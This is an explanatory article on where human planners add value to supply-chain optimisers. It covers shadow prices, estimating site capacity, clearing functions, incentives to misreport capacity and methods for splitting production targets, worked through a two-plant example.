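# Human judgement in large-scale optimisation: where automated planners need people, and why

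## What an automated planning system decides and what it leaves to people

Supply planning means deciding how much of each product to make, buy, store and ship, at which sites and in which weeks. A firm with one factory and a few products can do this on a spreadsheet. When many factories share suppliers, machines and customers, firms tend to use an optimiser, which is software that computes a plan by minimising cost or maximising profit within stated limits. Public bodies use similar software to schedule power stations and route school buses. According to Supply Chain Management Review's *From human in the loop to human on the loop* (2026), most organisations already rely on such tools for demand, supply, stock and network design, and typically run them with a person in the loop. "Planner" here always means that person, who is responsible for the plan, although the field sometimes uses the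 word for software.

### How an optimiser computes a plan

A planning model has decisions, an objective and constraints. The decisions are the quantities the optimiser may set, such as next week's output at each plant. The objective is the quantity it minimises or maximises, usually cost or profit. The constraints are limits that every acceptable plan must respect, such as a plant's weekly capacity. A plan that respects every constraint in the model is feasible.

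Take a company with two plants and one product. Plant North has a nominal capacity (its rated output on paper) of 1,000 units a week and makes each unit for $10. Plant South has a nominal capacity of 800 a week, at $12 each. Head office wants 1,600 units a week from the two together, and every unit short costs the company $30. With N and S for the output of the two plants and U for the units short, the model reads:

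minimise 10N + 12S + 30U

subject to N ≤ 1,000, S ≤ 800, N + S + U = 1,600, and no quantity below zero.

A unit from North costs the least and a missing unit costs the most, so the optimiser fills North's capacity first and takes the remainder from South. It assigns 1,000 units to North and 600 to South, at a cost of $10,000 + $7,200 = $17,200. This plan meets the full target and leaves 200 units of capacity unused at South.

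Every cost and limit here grows in proportion to the quantities, which makes the model a linear programme. Analysts commonly use linear programmes to model complex supply chains, as Denton and colleagues (2006) note in *IBM Solves a Mixed-Integer Program to Optimize Its Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Adding yes-or-no or whole-number decisions, such as whether to open a line or start a full batch, turns the model into a mixed-integer programme, which is much harder to solve. Denton and colleagues thought general methods were practical mainly for fairly small mixed-integer programmes. That judgement is now out of date for at least some networks. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, describe a mixed-integer programme with about 500 megabytes of input that Microsoft's Azure cloud business solves every hour.

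Solving a linear programme produces both a plan and a shadow price for each constraint. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, defines the shadow price as the change in the best achievable objective from one more unit of the resource. With 1,001 units of capacity at North, the optimiser would make 1,001 units there and 599 at South for $17,198, which is $2 less than before, so the extra unit of capacity is worth $2. Extra capacity at South is worth nothing because 200 units there are already unused.

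Managers can easily misread that $2 shadow price as the most the company should pay for another unit from North. The company can pay up to $2 on top of the $10 variable cost. A manager who made this mistake would turn down a unit that costs $11 in total, even though it would replace a $12 unit from South. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* traces the error to the usual textbook definition, which omits that the variable cost has already been subtracted from the shadow price.

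The $2 figure also holds only while North's capacity is between 800 and 1,600 units, where each extra unit displaces one from South. Above 1,600, South has no units left to displace. Below 800, South is already full, so each unit of capacity that North loses adds a unit of shortage, at a net cost of $20. A manager who multiplied $2 by a 1,000-unit expansion would expect to save $2,000 a week but would save only $1,200. *Shadow Prices*, an article for managers who build their own models, warns that misreading such figures can lead to expensive mistakes, "especially unwarranted capital investments", and recommends checking the range. The software company AIMMS says in its manual chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* that such figures are of very limited use for models with whole-number decisions.

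"Optimal" therefore means best for the model as written. No feasible plan costs less than $17,200, provided that North can in fact make 1,000 units, South's units do cost $12, and nothing outside the objective matters. Assumptions like these often fail. Jensen and Bard observe in *Sensitivity Analysis*, a supplement to their textbook, that analysts rarely know every coefficient with certainty and may leave out variables or constraints at the start to keep a model tractable.

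### Planning levels and the weekly cycle

Large companies seldom plan everything in one model. In *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, an encyclopaedic survey of the field, Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025) explain that truly optimising the whole is often impractical, so firms divide the work into levels, an approach known as hierarchical planning. The decisions in the table below follow their account, and the planning horizons come from *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people and production planning systems work together.

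| Level | Looks ahead | Usual rhythm | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | More than 2 years | Yearly | Suppliers, plant capacity, distribution structure |
| Mid-term | 6 to 24 months | Monthly | Production quantities, stock levels, workforce |
| Short-term | Less than 6 months | Weekly or daily | Purchase quantities, batch sizes, vehicle routes |

Each level of planning constrains the one below it. In the sequence taught by UEN Pressbooks, an open textbook publisher, a firm draws up a twelve-month plan in monthly steps, turns it into a weekly plan for the next month or two, and then releases schedules to its suppliers. In practice, the boundaries between levels are looser. The chipmaker NXP Semiconductors runs its optimiser every week over a two-year horizon, according to *Improving Plan Stability in Semiconductor Manufacturing Through Stochastic Optimization* (Weijers, Sluijter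 and colleagues, 2025).

Each week, planning software pulls data such as stock, orders and capacities from the company's main record-keeping system, called an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. The optimiser produces a plan, planners review it, and the software sends the decisions back to the ERP system for execution. NXP's plan allocates wafers, the discs that carry the circuits, to factories week by week, and the factories do their own shop-floor planning. A patterned wafer usually takes 10 to 15 weeks to produce, so the company has to start most of them based on a forecast. The NXP model adds a penalty for each unit of demand that capacity cannot cover, as the two-plant model does with its $30 penalty.

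Most of the decisions the optimiser computes in a given week are never carried out. In the version of the cycle that Weijers and colleagues simulate, the company carries out only the current week's decisions, then updates the demand figures and recomputes the later weeks. Some firms also stop the software from changing the nearest weeks. Oliver Wight, a planning consultancy, teaches its clients to set a "planning time fence", a date before which the computer may not alter the schedule, because late changes can disrupt component deliveries, upset customers and raise costs.

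### Where a person may know better

The most familiar reason to keep a human planner is that the model lacks some information. Suppose a supplier phones North on Monday to say that Tuesday's parts will not arrive. Until somebody enters that news, the model still has North at 1,000 units, and the optimiser keeps producing plans that rely on capacity North does not have this week. Azani and colleagues make the general point that planning systems work from only some of the facts, while people hold tacit knowledge and can negotiate with the outside world. The ability to negotiate may matter as much as the knowledge, since a planner can ring the supplier back and ask for half the parts.

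But private knowledge does not guarantee a better plan. Azani and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Tong, Feiler and Larrick that people overvalue the information they have and undervalue the information they lack. The planner who took the supplier's call, for example, knows something true about North but may know very little about what South has promised to somebody else. Azani and colleagues also cite a 2004 finding by Zoryk-Schalla, Fransoo and de Kok that overconfidence influences planners' decisions when their intuition conflicts with the system's solution.

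An automated planning system also leaves out aims that nobody wrote into its objective. NXP's objective covered delivering on time and holding little stock, but included no penalty for changing the plan. The plan changed a great deal from week to week, partly because demand shifted and partly because a linear programme tends to settle at the extremes of what the constraints allow, so a small change in costs can change the plan a lot. In the two-plant network, if the estimate of South's unit cost fell from $10.01 to $9.99, the cheapest plan would switch from making 600 units at South and 1,000 at the other plant to making 800 at each. Any human planner would refuse to move 200 units between plants to save $2 in total.

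Planners need not always protect a plan's stability by hand. Weijers and colleagues gave the optimiser five demand scenarios instead of a single forecast, so that a plan had to do reasonably well under all of them. In simulations on NXP's data, the plans were more stable than those of the linear programme, with comparable stock and on-time delivery. The researchers call the work exploratory and have not yet tested other numbers of scenarios. Still, it suggests that some of what looks like human judgement makes up for a term missing from the model, which an analyst could add.

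Even with better models, someone would need the authority to change a limit or accept a loss. If head office raised the target to 1,900 units, the plants could still make only 1,800 between them, so the best plan would fall 100 units short and cost $22,600. The shadow prices would rise to $20 at North and $18 at South, so overtime at South would pay for itself at any premium below $18 a unit. The optimiser can calculate all of this, but someone with authority has to approve the overtime or choose which customer goes without. Someone also had to set the $30 penalty by deciding what a disappointed customer is worth. Oliver Wight's *Human Judgment in AI-Driven Supply Chains* gives similar examples, such as deciding how much extra cost to accept for a customer when production runs into trouble.

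### What the software does better

The case for the optimiser rests on volume, consistency and arithmetic. In *The Fifth Column*, DeJans (2026) describes one of the world's largest manufacturers, where dozens of planners used spreadsheets to coordinate production across several continents, hundreds of suppliers and dozens of product families. Their plans were feasible, he writes, "only because no single person ever saw all the constraints at once." Each planner could respect the limits they could see and still claim capacity that a colleague had also claimed. DeJans says the underlying problem was simple by textbook standards but went unsolved for years because the organisation was not ready to trust the mathematics. He works for Gurobi, which sells optimisation software, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism he describes is believable.

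People also cope badly with quantity. A 2022 experiment by Feiler and Tong, summarised by Azani and colleagues, found that people with nine data points could forecast worse than people with one, because they read meaning into noise. An optimiser applies the same costs and limits to every product, regardless of which plant manager complained most recently. Its plans can still be unstable, as the swings at NXP showed.

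Some researchers compare how well people and planning systems perform, while others look for ways to combine them. Wiers and de Kok, in a 2017 book cited by Azani and colleagues, propose automating routine tasks and leaving complex decisions to people. This is sensible but incomplete, because complexity can come from a plan's size or from unexpected events. Software should compute a plan with ten thousand products and no surprises, but even a small plan covering two plants needs a person when a supplier has just gone bankrupt.

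### Four points at which people act

Planners can intervene before the optimiser runs, between the run and the release of the plan, or after the system has started to act.

In an input adjustment, the planner changes a forecast, a capacity or another figure before the run, and the optimiser works out the consequences. If North's manager agrees to overtime for 50 units, the planner raises the limit from 1,000 to 1,050. The new plan is 1,050 and 550, at $17,100 before any overtime premium. Oracle's product note *Replan an Inventory Optimization Plan for User-Specific Edits* describes a feature that lets planners edit the safety stock for particular periods, save the edit and run the plan again. Oracle calls the edit an override, but it is an input adjustment because the software recalculates the plan afterwards.

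Strictly, an override is a change to the optimiser's output. The planner could type 1,050 and 550 directly into the finished plan. The quantities would be the same, but the plan would break a limit still in the model, and nothing else would adjust. This hardly matters with one product and two plants, but in a real network the parts and lorries would remain on order for the old quantities. Fransoo and Wiers, in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, studied overrides by comparing planners' actual decisions with the system's proposals. Azani and colleagues report them as arguing that planners change the output mainly because the system lacks necessary information, and could often change parameters instead if they had the feedback to do so. A 2009 design by Silva partly allows this by separating hard constraints, which nobody may alter, from soft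 ones, which planners may adjust.

Adjusting inputs can also cause problems. In a 2021 laboratory experiment by Haeussler and colleagues, also covered in the review, suppliers kept updating their lead times to protect themselves against penalties and late deliveries. Although each update was a reasonable precaution, together they caused overproduction and excess stock, which prompted further interventions.

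Approval means that a plan takes effect only after a person agrees to it. NXP's Wafer Workbench works this way. It simulates how new demand would affect the existing plan, but the official plan changes only when planners decide to change it. Schelthoff, Andriansyah and Moors (2025), in *Plan Stability as a Key Performance Indicator in Semiconductor Wafer Planning*, report that the tool cut infeasible plans to zero a week, reduced planning effort by about 40% and reduced plan changes by about 80%, with service at the desired level. These are the company's own figures, without a comparison group, and they cover the whole tool, so they don't show how much the approval step contributed. Approval often comes with a right to override, as at Microsoft, where planners confirm the optimiser's plan or change it.

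Under supervision, the system acts by itself and a person can intervene, which the trade press calls having a human "on the loop". If the human planner is ill, busy or asleep, the plan goes ahead, whereas a plan that needs approval would wait. Autonomy comes in degrees, because companies can also mix the two, for instance by letting small changes through and holding large ones for approval.

### How little research studies the planner

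Researchers have written far more about planning algorithms than about the people who use them. Azani and colleagues searched Web of Science for English-language work from 2000 onwards and found 59,404 articles on production planning. Of these, 34,397 concerned the design of planning systems and only 856, or about 1.4%, discussed people. They narrowed the 856 to 55 by filtering titles, then to 15 by reading them. They found nine more by following citations, so their review of more than two decades of research includes 24 papers.

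The large counts are rough because they depend on keywords. The search for papers about people used "mental", "human decision", "cognitive" and "bias". "Bias" may well have matched papers about statistical bias, and the search would have missed any study of overrides that used none of the four terms. But no plausible correction would close so large a gap. The 24 papers also contain less evidence than one might expect, because Azani and colleagues class nine of them as conceptual models, which leaves fifteen with experiments or field data.

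To fill the gap, they turn to research on forecasting, where psychologists and management scholars have studied for decades how people correct computer-generated numbers. This research shows that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they may modify it. But in a 2021 case study by Fildes and Goodwin, managers kept using a poorly performing forecasting system because they could overwrite its suggestions. Forecasting is also simpler than planning, because a forecaster can raise one number without lowering the others, whereas a planner who gives a product more of North's 1,000 units has to take them from something else.

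## Judging how much capacity a site really has

Before sharing out North's 1,000 units, a planner needs to know whether North can make them. The optimiser treats 1,000 as a fixed limit because somebody typed it in, perhaps years ago, and it will fill the plant to exactly that level if the cost is right. The figure is only an estimate, because North's weekly output depends on which products it runs, how often it switches between them, who turns up and what breaks. North may also run out of a part that South uses too.

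### From the rating to the record

A site's nominal capacity often differs from its demonstrated capacity, which is the output it has sustained in recent periods. eCampusOntario's *Key Capacity Measures and Performance Indicators*, an open textbook chapter, describes effective capacity, which usually falls between the two and equals nominal capacity minus planned downtime, maintenance and similar allowances. If maintenance and changeovers at North take up the time needed to make 80 units a week, its effective capacity is 920 units rather than 1,000. If it actually makes 880, its efficiency (actual output divided by effective capacity) is 96%, and the other 40 units were lost to unplanned events such as breakdowns and staff absences.

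Set-up time alone can make a machine's capacity vary with the number of products it makes. Seiringer, Altendorfer and Uzsoy (2025), in *Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions*, simulate machines that run for 1,440 minutes a day and need 72 minutes of set-up for each product. With two products, set-up takes 144 minutes, or 10% of the day, and a third product would take another 5%. Asmundsson, in *Tractable nonlinear capacity models for aggregate production planning*, argues more generally that capacity depends heavily on product mix and workload, and attributes the gap between planned and actual lead times to this.

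Oliver Wight's glossary entry *Demonstrated Performance* says that plans built on anything other than demonstrated performance are "a wish list". Demonstrated performance is a good default, but it reflects last month's products and staff, so a planner still has to check whether those have changed.

### What a wrong figure costs

Suppose North really makes 880 units a week, and head office still wants 1,600 from the two plants. The table shows what happens with three different entries for North's capacity.

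| Capacity entered for North | North makes | South makes | Units short | Cost of the week | Shadow price at North |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 880 | 600 | 120 | $19,600 | $2 |
| 880 | 880 | 720 | 0 | $17,440 | $2 |
| 700 | 700 | 800 | 100 | $19,600 | $20 |

With the nominal figure, the optimiser produces the original plan, and North falls 120 units short. South had enough spare capacity to cover the gap, but the plan did not use it. The week costs $8,800 at North, $7,200 at South and $3,600 in shortages. If 880 is entered instead, the optimiser moves the 120 units to South in advance, which saves $2,160 without a new machine or an extra shift.

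In the last row, North's manager has had a bad month and reports 700 to be safe. The optimiser fills South to its limit of 800 and leaves 100 units unmade, although North could make 180 more. By coincidence, this cautious figure costs the same as the optimistic one.

The cost per unit of error is very different, though. Each overstated unit replaces a $12 unit from South with a $30 shortage, a loss of $18. Each understated unit costs only $2 while South has spare capacity, then $20 once South is full. The first 80 units of the manager's caution cost the company $160, and the next 100 cost $2,000.

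The jump in North's shadow price from $2 to $20 suggests that somebody may have understated North's capacity. But a real shortage of capacity has the same effect. The price was also $20 when head office asked for 1,900 units and both capacities were right. If neither the target nor South's capacity has changed, the planner should ring North before doing anything else. Otherwise the company may pay a premium of $15 a unit for overtime because another unit seems to be worth $20, and so spend an extra $1,500 on 100 units that North could have made in normal hours.

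Overstated capacity produces no such warning. The shadow price is $2 whether the planner enters a capacity of 1,000 or 880, so the error appears only when somebody compares the plan with what North made.

### Delays that grow as a site fills

Even an accurate figure of 880 is a simplification, because output also depends on how much work is waiting. In the simplest queueing model, jobs arrive at random at a single machine and take random lengths of time. The average time a job spends in the shop is the average processing time divided by the share of time the machine is idle. If jobs average one hour of processing, they spend an average of 5 hours in the shop when the machine is 80% busy, 10 hours at 90% and 20 hours at 95%. The work still gets done, but more of it finishes after the week it was planned for.

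A clearing function describes this effect in a form that a planning model can use. Missbauer and Uzsoy (2020), in *Univariate Clearing Functions*, define it as a relation between a resource's expected output in a planning period and some measure of the work available to it. Gopalswamy and Uzsoy (2017), in *An Iterative Refinement Approach to Fitting Clearing Functions to Data*, use a version that Karmarkar proposed in 1989:

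output = K₁ × workload ÷ (K₂ + workload)

The workload is the unfinished work at the start of the period plus whatever the plan releases during it. K₁ is a ceiling that output approaches but never reaches, and K₂ is the workload at which output is half the ceiling. Each extra unit of work adds less output than the one before, whereas under a fixed capacity output equals the workload up to the limit and then stops rising.

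Analysts often replace the curve with a few straight lines to keep the model easy to solve. For example, South's weekly output might be capped at the smallest of three amounts: its workload, 300 units plus half its workload, and 800 units. South would then finish everything within the week up to a workload of 600 units, which is what the original plan gave it. The corrected plan sends it 720. If South starts the week with no backlog, it would finish only 300 + 360 = 660, and the week would cost $18,520 instead of $17,440.

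The missing 60 units carry over, so South finishes 690 the next week and 705 the week after. Output settles at 720 only once the plant permanently holds about 120 unfinished units. A planner who had only the figure of 800 would expect no trouble, because the plant would be at 90% of capacity. Knowing about the buildup, the planner would start some of the work a week early and accept the extra stock.

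In simulations by Seiringer and colleagues, increasing a plant's load raised costs much more when demand varied widely. The simulations compared a clearing-function model with material requirements planning (MRP), a standard method that counts back from each due date by a fixed lead time, however busy the plant is. With steady demand, both methods cost the same, and raising the average load from 80% to 90% increased the cost from 178 to 198 units. With widely varying demand, the same increase in load raised the cost from 272 to 457 under MRP and from 216 to 353 under the clearing-function model.

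However, these results are weak evidence for the curve itself. The model's clearing function limited output only by the work available and the machine's maximum, so it left out congestion. The model's advantage came from setting a separate release date for each order. When Seiringer and colleagues added a congestion limit in one of the 90% cases, the mildest version left the cost unchanged at 387, but the most pessimistic raised it to 898 because the model started orders about four days ahead instead of about one. In a larger simulated plant with 32 end products, MRP was cheaper when forecasts were accurate, but the clearing-function model was cheaper by up to 1,500 units when demand changed just before delivery.

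Companies also struggle to estimate the curve. Gopalswamy and Uzsoy explain that output depends on failures, staffing and shop-floor scheduling as well as workload, and that companies can observe only the workloads their plans produce. In 2017 they thought the field still had no reliable fitting procedure to give practitioners. They do see one clear benefit in such models, which give capacity a shadow price even when a site is not full. In the ordinary two-plant model, by contrast, extra capacity at South is worth nothing at 720 units, although South may already be slowing down.

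### Correcting the figure before a run

A planner without a fitted curve can still estimate capacity much better than by relying on the rating. The first step is to compare nominal with demonstrated capacity, using only weeks in which the site had enough work to reach its limit. Suppose North's last eight such weeks produced 900, 870, 890, 860, 910, 880, 840 and 890 units. The average is 880, so the planner has to explain a shortfall of 120 units against the rating.

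The planner then asks staff at North what has changed. A new product, a vacancy on the night shift or a machine just back from repair will alter next week's output but won't show up in the figures for the last eight weeks.

North's manager should also say which limits are fixed and which the company could raise by paying more. Paying more won't change the size of an oven this week or a legal limit on working hours, but it can often add shifts. When a limit can be raised, it is better to model the extra capacity as a separate source with its own price than to raise the site's limit. With North at 880, the optimiser would use overtime there only if the premium were below $2 a unit, because South still has room at $12.

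The planner can then try a range instead of a single number, running the model at 840, 880 and 910 to see how much the plan changes. If South has to fix its schedule before anyone knows how North's week will go, the planner must still commit to one figure. Entering 840 instead of 880 costs $80 more in a week when North makes 880, and saves $720 in a week when it makes only 840. The lower figure is therefore cheaper on average if North makes only 840 in more than one week in ten. More generally, overstatement costs $18 a unit here and mild understatement $2, so the best entry is one that North will reach about nine weeks in ten. Eight weeks of data are too few to determine that figure precisely, but it is probably nearer 850 than 880.

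After rerunning the model, the planner records the figure, who supplied it, the reason for it and the date it expires. The expiry date is easy to forget. If North loses a machine for two weeks and nobody restores the old figure afterwards, the adjusted figure, which was correct during the outage, will be too low. A paper in the National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) already called for companies to continuously measure their available capacity and how they use it.

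### Limits that nobody put in the model

Sometimes the planning software has no capacity figure at all. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) describes an example from a supermarket chain whose software proposed orders for each store. The researchers compared these proposals with managers' actual orders, using shipment and sales data for 19,417 combinations of item and store across five stores. They found that managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones.

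That might be sensible if, for example, a store's staff can unpack 300 cases a day and the software proposes 200 for Thursday and 400 for Saturday. Moving 100 cases from Saturday to Thursday means holding them two days longer, but it lets the staff get everything onto the shelves. If the software counts stock but has no term for unpacking, the manager's change looks like a mistake.

The researchers tested which product characteristics were associated with the changes. These included case size relative to average demand, shelf space, product variety and demand uncertainty. They concluded that the managers were probably allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, both of which the system ignored.

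The researchers then used these statistical relationships to build a method that adjusts the software's proposals roughly as managers would. It draws on management coefficients theory, the idea that a rule fitted to managers' past decisions can outperform the managers because it keeps their usual judgement without their inconsistency. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar number of days of stock. The managers' overrides had therefore corrected the software's proposals and also provided evidence that the software was missing a limit.

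The study covers only one chain and compares workload and stock, not profit. It also infers the managers' reasons from patterns in their orders. The authors note that managers may depart from the software because their incentives differ from its objective, and smoothing the workload does make a manager's own week easier. In this case, though, the company also bore the handling cost.

ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, applied the same idea one step up the chain, at the distribution centre of a large Dutch retailer. On the retailer's data, sending some store orders early cut the centre's capacity shortage by 50% without major problems in the stores. This time an optimisation method chose which orders to move, so the limit had passed from somebody's head into the model.

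### Testing what more capacity is worth

Once a planner knows which limits can move, the company has to decide whether moving them is worth the money. Shadow prices are of little use in a model with whole-number decisions, but an analyst can raise a limit by one and solve the model again.

*Practice-Based Optimization for the Strategic Locomotive Assignment Problem* (Kim, Hijazi and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a major North American freight railway to assign locomotives to a weekly schedule of more than 10,000 train legs. Trains need more power on some stretches than on others, so crews attach or detach locomotives along the way. A detached locomotive goes through maintenance and inspection before its next train. The number of these operations a terminal can handle in a day depends on its crews, track and coordination with dispatchers.

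The researchers began with the number the railway's current plan allowed at each terminal on each day. Allowing one more wherever the plan already had some cut the modelled weekly cost by 1.5%, and allowing two more cut it by 2.8%. After that the gains shrank. With five more, up to a maximum of six a day, no terminal used its full allowance. The researchers say even a 1% saving is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a week.

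Opening particular terminals on particular days saved more than opening them for whole weeks. Some existing slots went unused in plan after plan, so the railway could give them up at no cost. But the optimiser could not determine how much a terminal could expand. Railway staff judged that the most feasible expansion in the near term was to double the current allowances, up to six a day.

These savings come from model runs rather than a trial on the railway, and they don't subtract the cost of hiring crews or laying track. They may also be less exact than they look. In a separate test of the solver, the better of two methods left a gap of about 3% between its plan and the proven limit on how good any plan could be. Some restricted versions of the model also produced cheaper plans than the unrestricted one, which could not happen if the solver had finished both. Part of a 1.5% difference might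 therefore come from where the search stopped, so the pattern of shrinking gains is more credible than the exact percentages.

### Capacity decided years ahead

A planner can correct North's capacity every Monday, but a company that builds data centres has to commit years before it knows what it will need, because land, utility connections and construction take that long. *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (Olavson, 2019) describes how Google handled this. Empty data-centre space costs Google much less than being unable to install servers when a product needs them, so it planned for demand well above the middle of the forecast. In both cases one kind of error is far worse than the other, which is why North's planner enters a figure below the average.

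Google had only a short history to learn from and a single worldwide series to forecast, so Olavson's team did not rely on one statistical model. He describes three possible forecasts, based on expected revenue, past growth in computing and storage use, and the electrical power that data centres have consumed. People had to explain the gaps between the forecasts and approve a single figure. He thinks that handing managers all three and letting them choose would shirk responsibility. Combining them in one model would not help anyone ask whether the future will resemble the past.

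Olavson's evidence comes from a related problem, the stock of components for building servers. Forecasts from Google's product teams and its finance staff could differ by a factor of two, and the people buying components had to guess which to believe. Olavson's team first tried to forecast without human judgement. The statistical forecasts would have required three times the existing safety stock, because past product launches had caused sudden jumps in demand and the model had to allow for another at any time, even though the product teams often knew when the next launch was coming. Google never put that system into use.

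The company adopted a process that compared the product teams' forecasts with statistical ones and made both sides agree on a figure. Safety stock fell to 0.6 times its original level, and an excess of components equal to about 30% of the forecast disappeared. This is one company's account, written by the head of the team responsible, and the results of the fully automated version are projections. Human knowledge of launches clearly helped, but the team improved its statistics at the same time, by forecasting computing and storage load instead of individual components, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from human knowledge.

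### Why people report the wrong number

A capacity figure is also a commitment, and people who expect to answer for a commitment tend to keep it small. Oliver Wight's *Planned Capacity* defines planned capacity as the hours the shop floor commits to the planner. If North's manager reports 700, North will meet its plan even in a bad week. It would have missed a plan based on 880 in three of the eight weeks listed earlier. The caution costs $2,160, which appears in South's production bill and head office's missed orders rather than in North's results. In the experiment by Haeussler and colleagues, the suppliers who kept adjusting their lead times to avoid penalties behaved in much the same way.

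Other people gain from a high capacity figure. A manager who wants a new product line, or who once justified a machine by promising 1,000 units, has little reason to admit that the real figure is 880. Head office may also prefer the higher number because it lets them put off refusing a customer. At Google, Olavson found that the product teams' demand forecasts could be "aspirational". The component buyers risked blame for a shortage if they discounted those forecasts, and for excess stock if they raised the figure from finance.

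Records of past estimates can reveal both habits, but overstatement is much easier to catch. If North reports a capacity of 1,000 every week but makes about 880 with plenty of work waiting, its estimates are always too high, whereas honest errors would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

Understated capacity is hard to detect because the site's output matches its estimate. If the planner assigns North 700 units, North makes 700, and after two months its demonstrated capacity is 700 as well. To catch this, the company has to record how much work it sent and how many hours the machines stood idle, as well as the output. The planner can also test the estimate by sending North the 100 units left over once South is full at 800. If North fails to make them, the shortfall is no larger than if they had never been sent.

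The date of each estimate matters too. A manager who reports 1,000 in January and changes it to 880 the day before production will look accurate if only the last estimate counts, but South will have set its shifts weeks earlier. Google's team avoided this by judging the forecast in place while the company could still act on it, and by tracing any large shortage or excess to its cause.

Records used mainly for blame would give managers another reason to be cautious. Google also required several groups to approve the same figure: product teams, who suffer most from shortages; finance staff, who worry about excess; and operations teams, who carry out the plan. At the two-plant company, both North's manager and whoever answers for missed orders would have to approve North's figure of 700.

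## Splitting a network target among products and sites

With North's capacity corrected to 880 units a week and South's at 800, the two plants can make 1,680 units, so head office's target of 1,600 looks safe. Now suppose the company sells two products instead of one, X and Y, which cost the same to make and use the same capacity per unit. Customers buy 1,000 units of X a week and 600 of Y. Both plants can make X, but only South has the equipment for Y. The target of 1,600 doesn't specify how many of each product to make, or where. Planners have to split it into a target for each product at each plant, a step they call disaggregation.

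### Why totals come first

The core of hierarchical planning is deciding totals before details. *Hierarchical integration of production planning and scheduling* (Hax and Meal, 1973) proposed the method for factories that make goods in batches. In 1977 Bitran and Hax turned its later steps into small optimisation problems. *Hierarchical Production Planning* (Bitran and Tirupati, 1989) illustrates the levels with a luggage maker. A suitcase in a particular colour is an item. Items with the same frame form a family, because the factory can switch between them with little extra set-up. Families of same-sized suitcases form a product type.

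The company first plans a year of production by product type, so that it can build stock before a busy season. It then splits only the coming period's total, first among product families and then among items, so it does not need to forecast demand for a single item, such as a green suitcase, eleven months ahead.

Totals are also easier to forecast. If the forecasts for X and Y each typically miss by 100 units, and the errors are independent, a forecast for the two together typically misses by about 141 units rather than 200, because some of the errors cancel. But Bitran and Tirupati see the main advantage as managers being able to follow a plan for a few product types and question its numbers, when they would likely get lost in a plan for thousands of items.

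*A Comparison of Heuristic Methods Used in Hierarchical Production Planning* (Haas, Hax and Welsch, 1979) gives the example of a company that may want to limit overtime before adding a third shift, so that workers don't get used to hours they will soon lose. Managers can see roughly what that limit will do if the plan is made of totals, but if it fixes every item at once, they struggle to tell which of thousands of quantities to change.

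The American Olean Tile Company, an early user of a hierarchical system, spent five months of an analyst's time and about $10,000 in computer charges on it. *A Hierarchical Production Planning System* (1985) reports savings of $400,000 to $750,000 a year in distribution costs. The company also introduced new sales forecasts and improved coordination between manufacturing and marketing, so the savings may not all come from the planning method. In *Fixing the disconnect in production planning*, Miller (2025) still treats close links between long-run plans and short-run schedules as necessary for running factories well.

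### Three ways to split a total

The simplest rule gives each item the same share of production that it had of past sales:

item's production = total × item's past sales ÷ past sales of all items

X accounted for 1,000 of every 1,600 units sold, so the plants make 1,000 of X and 600 of Y. This rule ignores stock. If the company already holds 600 units of X and 200 of Y, production will bring its stock to 1,600 units of X, enough for 1.6 weeks, and 800 of Y, enough for 1.33 weeks.

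Past shares also lag behind changes in demand. Bitran and Tirupati, who use them to forecast individual items, suggest updating them by exponential smoothing, which blends the latest share with the old one. If the latest week counts for 20% and Y's sales jump from 600 to 800, Y makes up 44.4% of that week's sales, but its smoothed share rises only from 37.5% to 38.9%.

A second rule, equal run-out time, takes stock into account. An item's run-out time is how long its stock plus planned production will last at the expected rate of demand, and the rule makes this the same for every item:

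run-out time = (total stock + total production) ÷ total weekly demand

item's production = run-out time × item's weekly demand − item's stock

Here the run-out time is (800 + 1,600) ÷ 1,600 = 1.5 weeks. The company needs 1,500 units of X and has 600, so it makes 900. It needs 900 of Y and has 200, so it makes 700. A company that keeps safety stock subtracts it from the stock figures first. If an item already has more than enough stock, the formula gives a negative quantity, so the planner sets that item's production to zero and repeats the calculation for the others.

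Bitran and Tirupati justify the rule by its effect on set-ups. A factory has to prepare its machines for a family as soon as any item in the family runs out, so it can put off the set-up longest if all the items run out together. But the rule leaves out what each set-up costs, how uncertain the demand for each item is, how much profit the item earns and which plants can make it.

The third approach uses a second optimisation to bring set-up costs back in. For the families within a product type, Bitran and Hax choose the quantities that

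minimise the sum of (set-up cost × annual demand ÷ quantity per run)

The product families' quantities must add up to the total, and each must stay within a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit covers the period's demand and safety stock, and the upper limit prevents overstocking. A family's annual demand divided by its quantity per run is its number of set-ups a year. Multiplying that number by the cost of a set-up and adding up the results for all families gives the yearly set-up cost. If neither limit binds, this cost is lowest when each family's quantity is proportional to the square root of its set-up cost times its demand.

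Suppose X and Y are two families with the same set-up cost. The square roots of 1,000 and 600 are about 31.6 and 24.5, which gives 902 units of X and 698 of Y. This is close to the equal run-out split only by coincidence. If a set-up for Y cost twice as much as one for X, the split would be 764 and 836, because larger batches of Y would mean fewer of the expensive set-ups. South can't make 836, so the analyst would also have to enter its capacity as an upper limit. The formula assumes that demand is steady and forecasts are accurate. It also leaves out holding costs, on the assumption that the total has already fixed them.

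Haas and colleagues compared four splitting methods on 112 sets of simulated data, each covering a year at a company modelled on a large tyre manufacturer. Two of the methods were equal run-out and the optimisation by Bitran and Hax. The other two were rules based on standard economic batch sizes. Hax and Meal's original rule scales the batches up or down to fit the total, while an older rule by Winters makes full batches of as many families as will fit.

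Equal run-out did best when set-up costs were low, all families had the same costs and forecast errors could exceed 24%. It did badly when set-up costs were high or varied between families. Hax and Meal's rule was the most reliable. In its eleven worst results for late orders, it averaged 307 more late units than the best method in each case, compared with 618 for the optimisation, 1,105 for equal run-out and 9,304 for Winters's rule.

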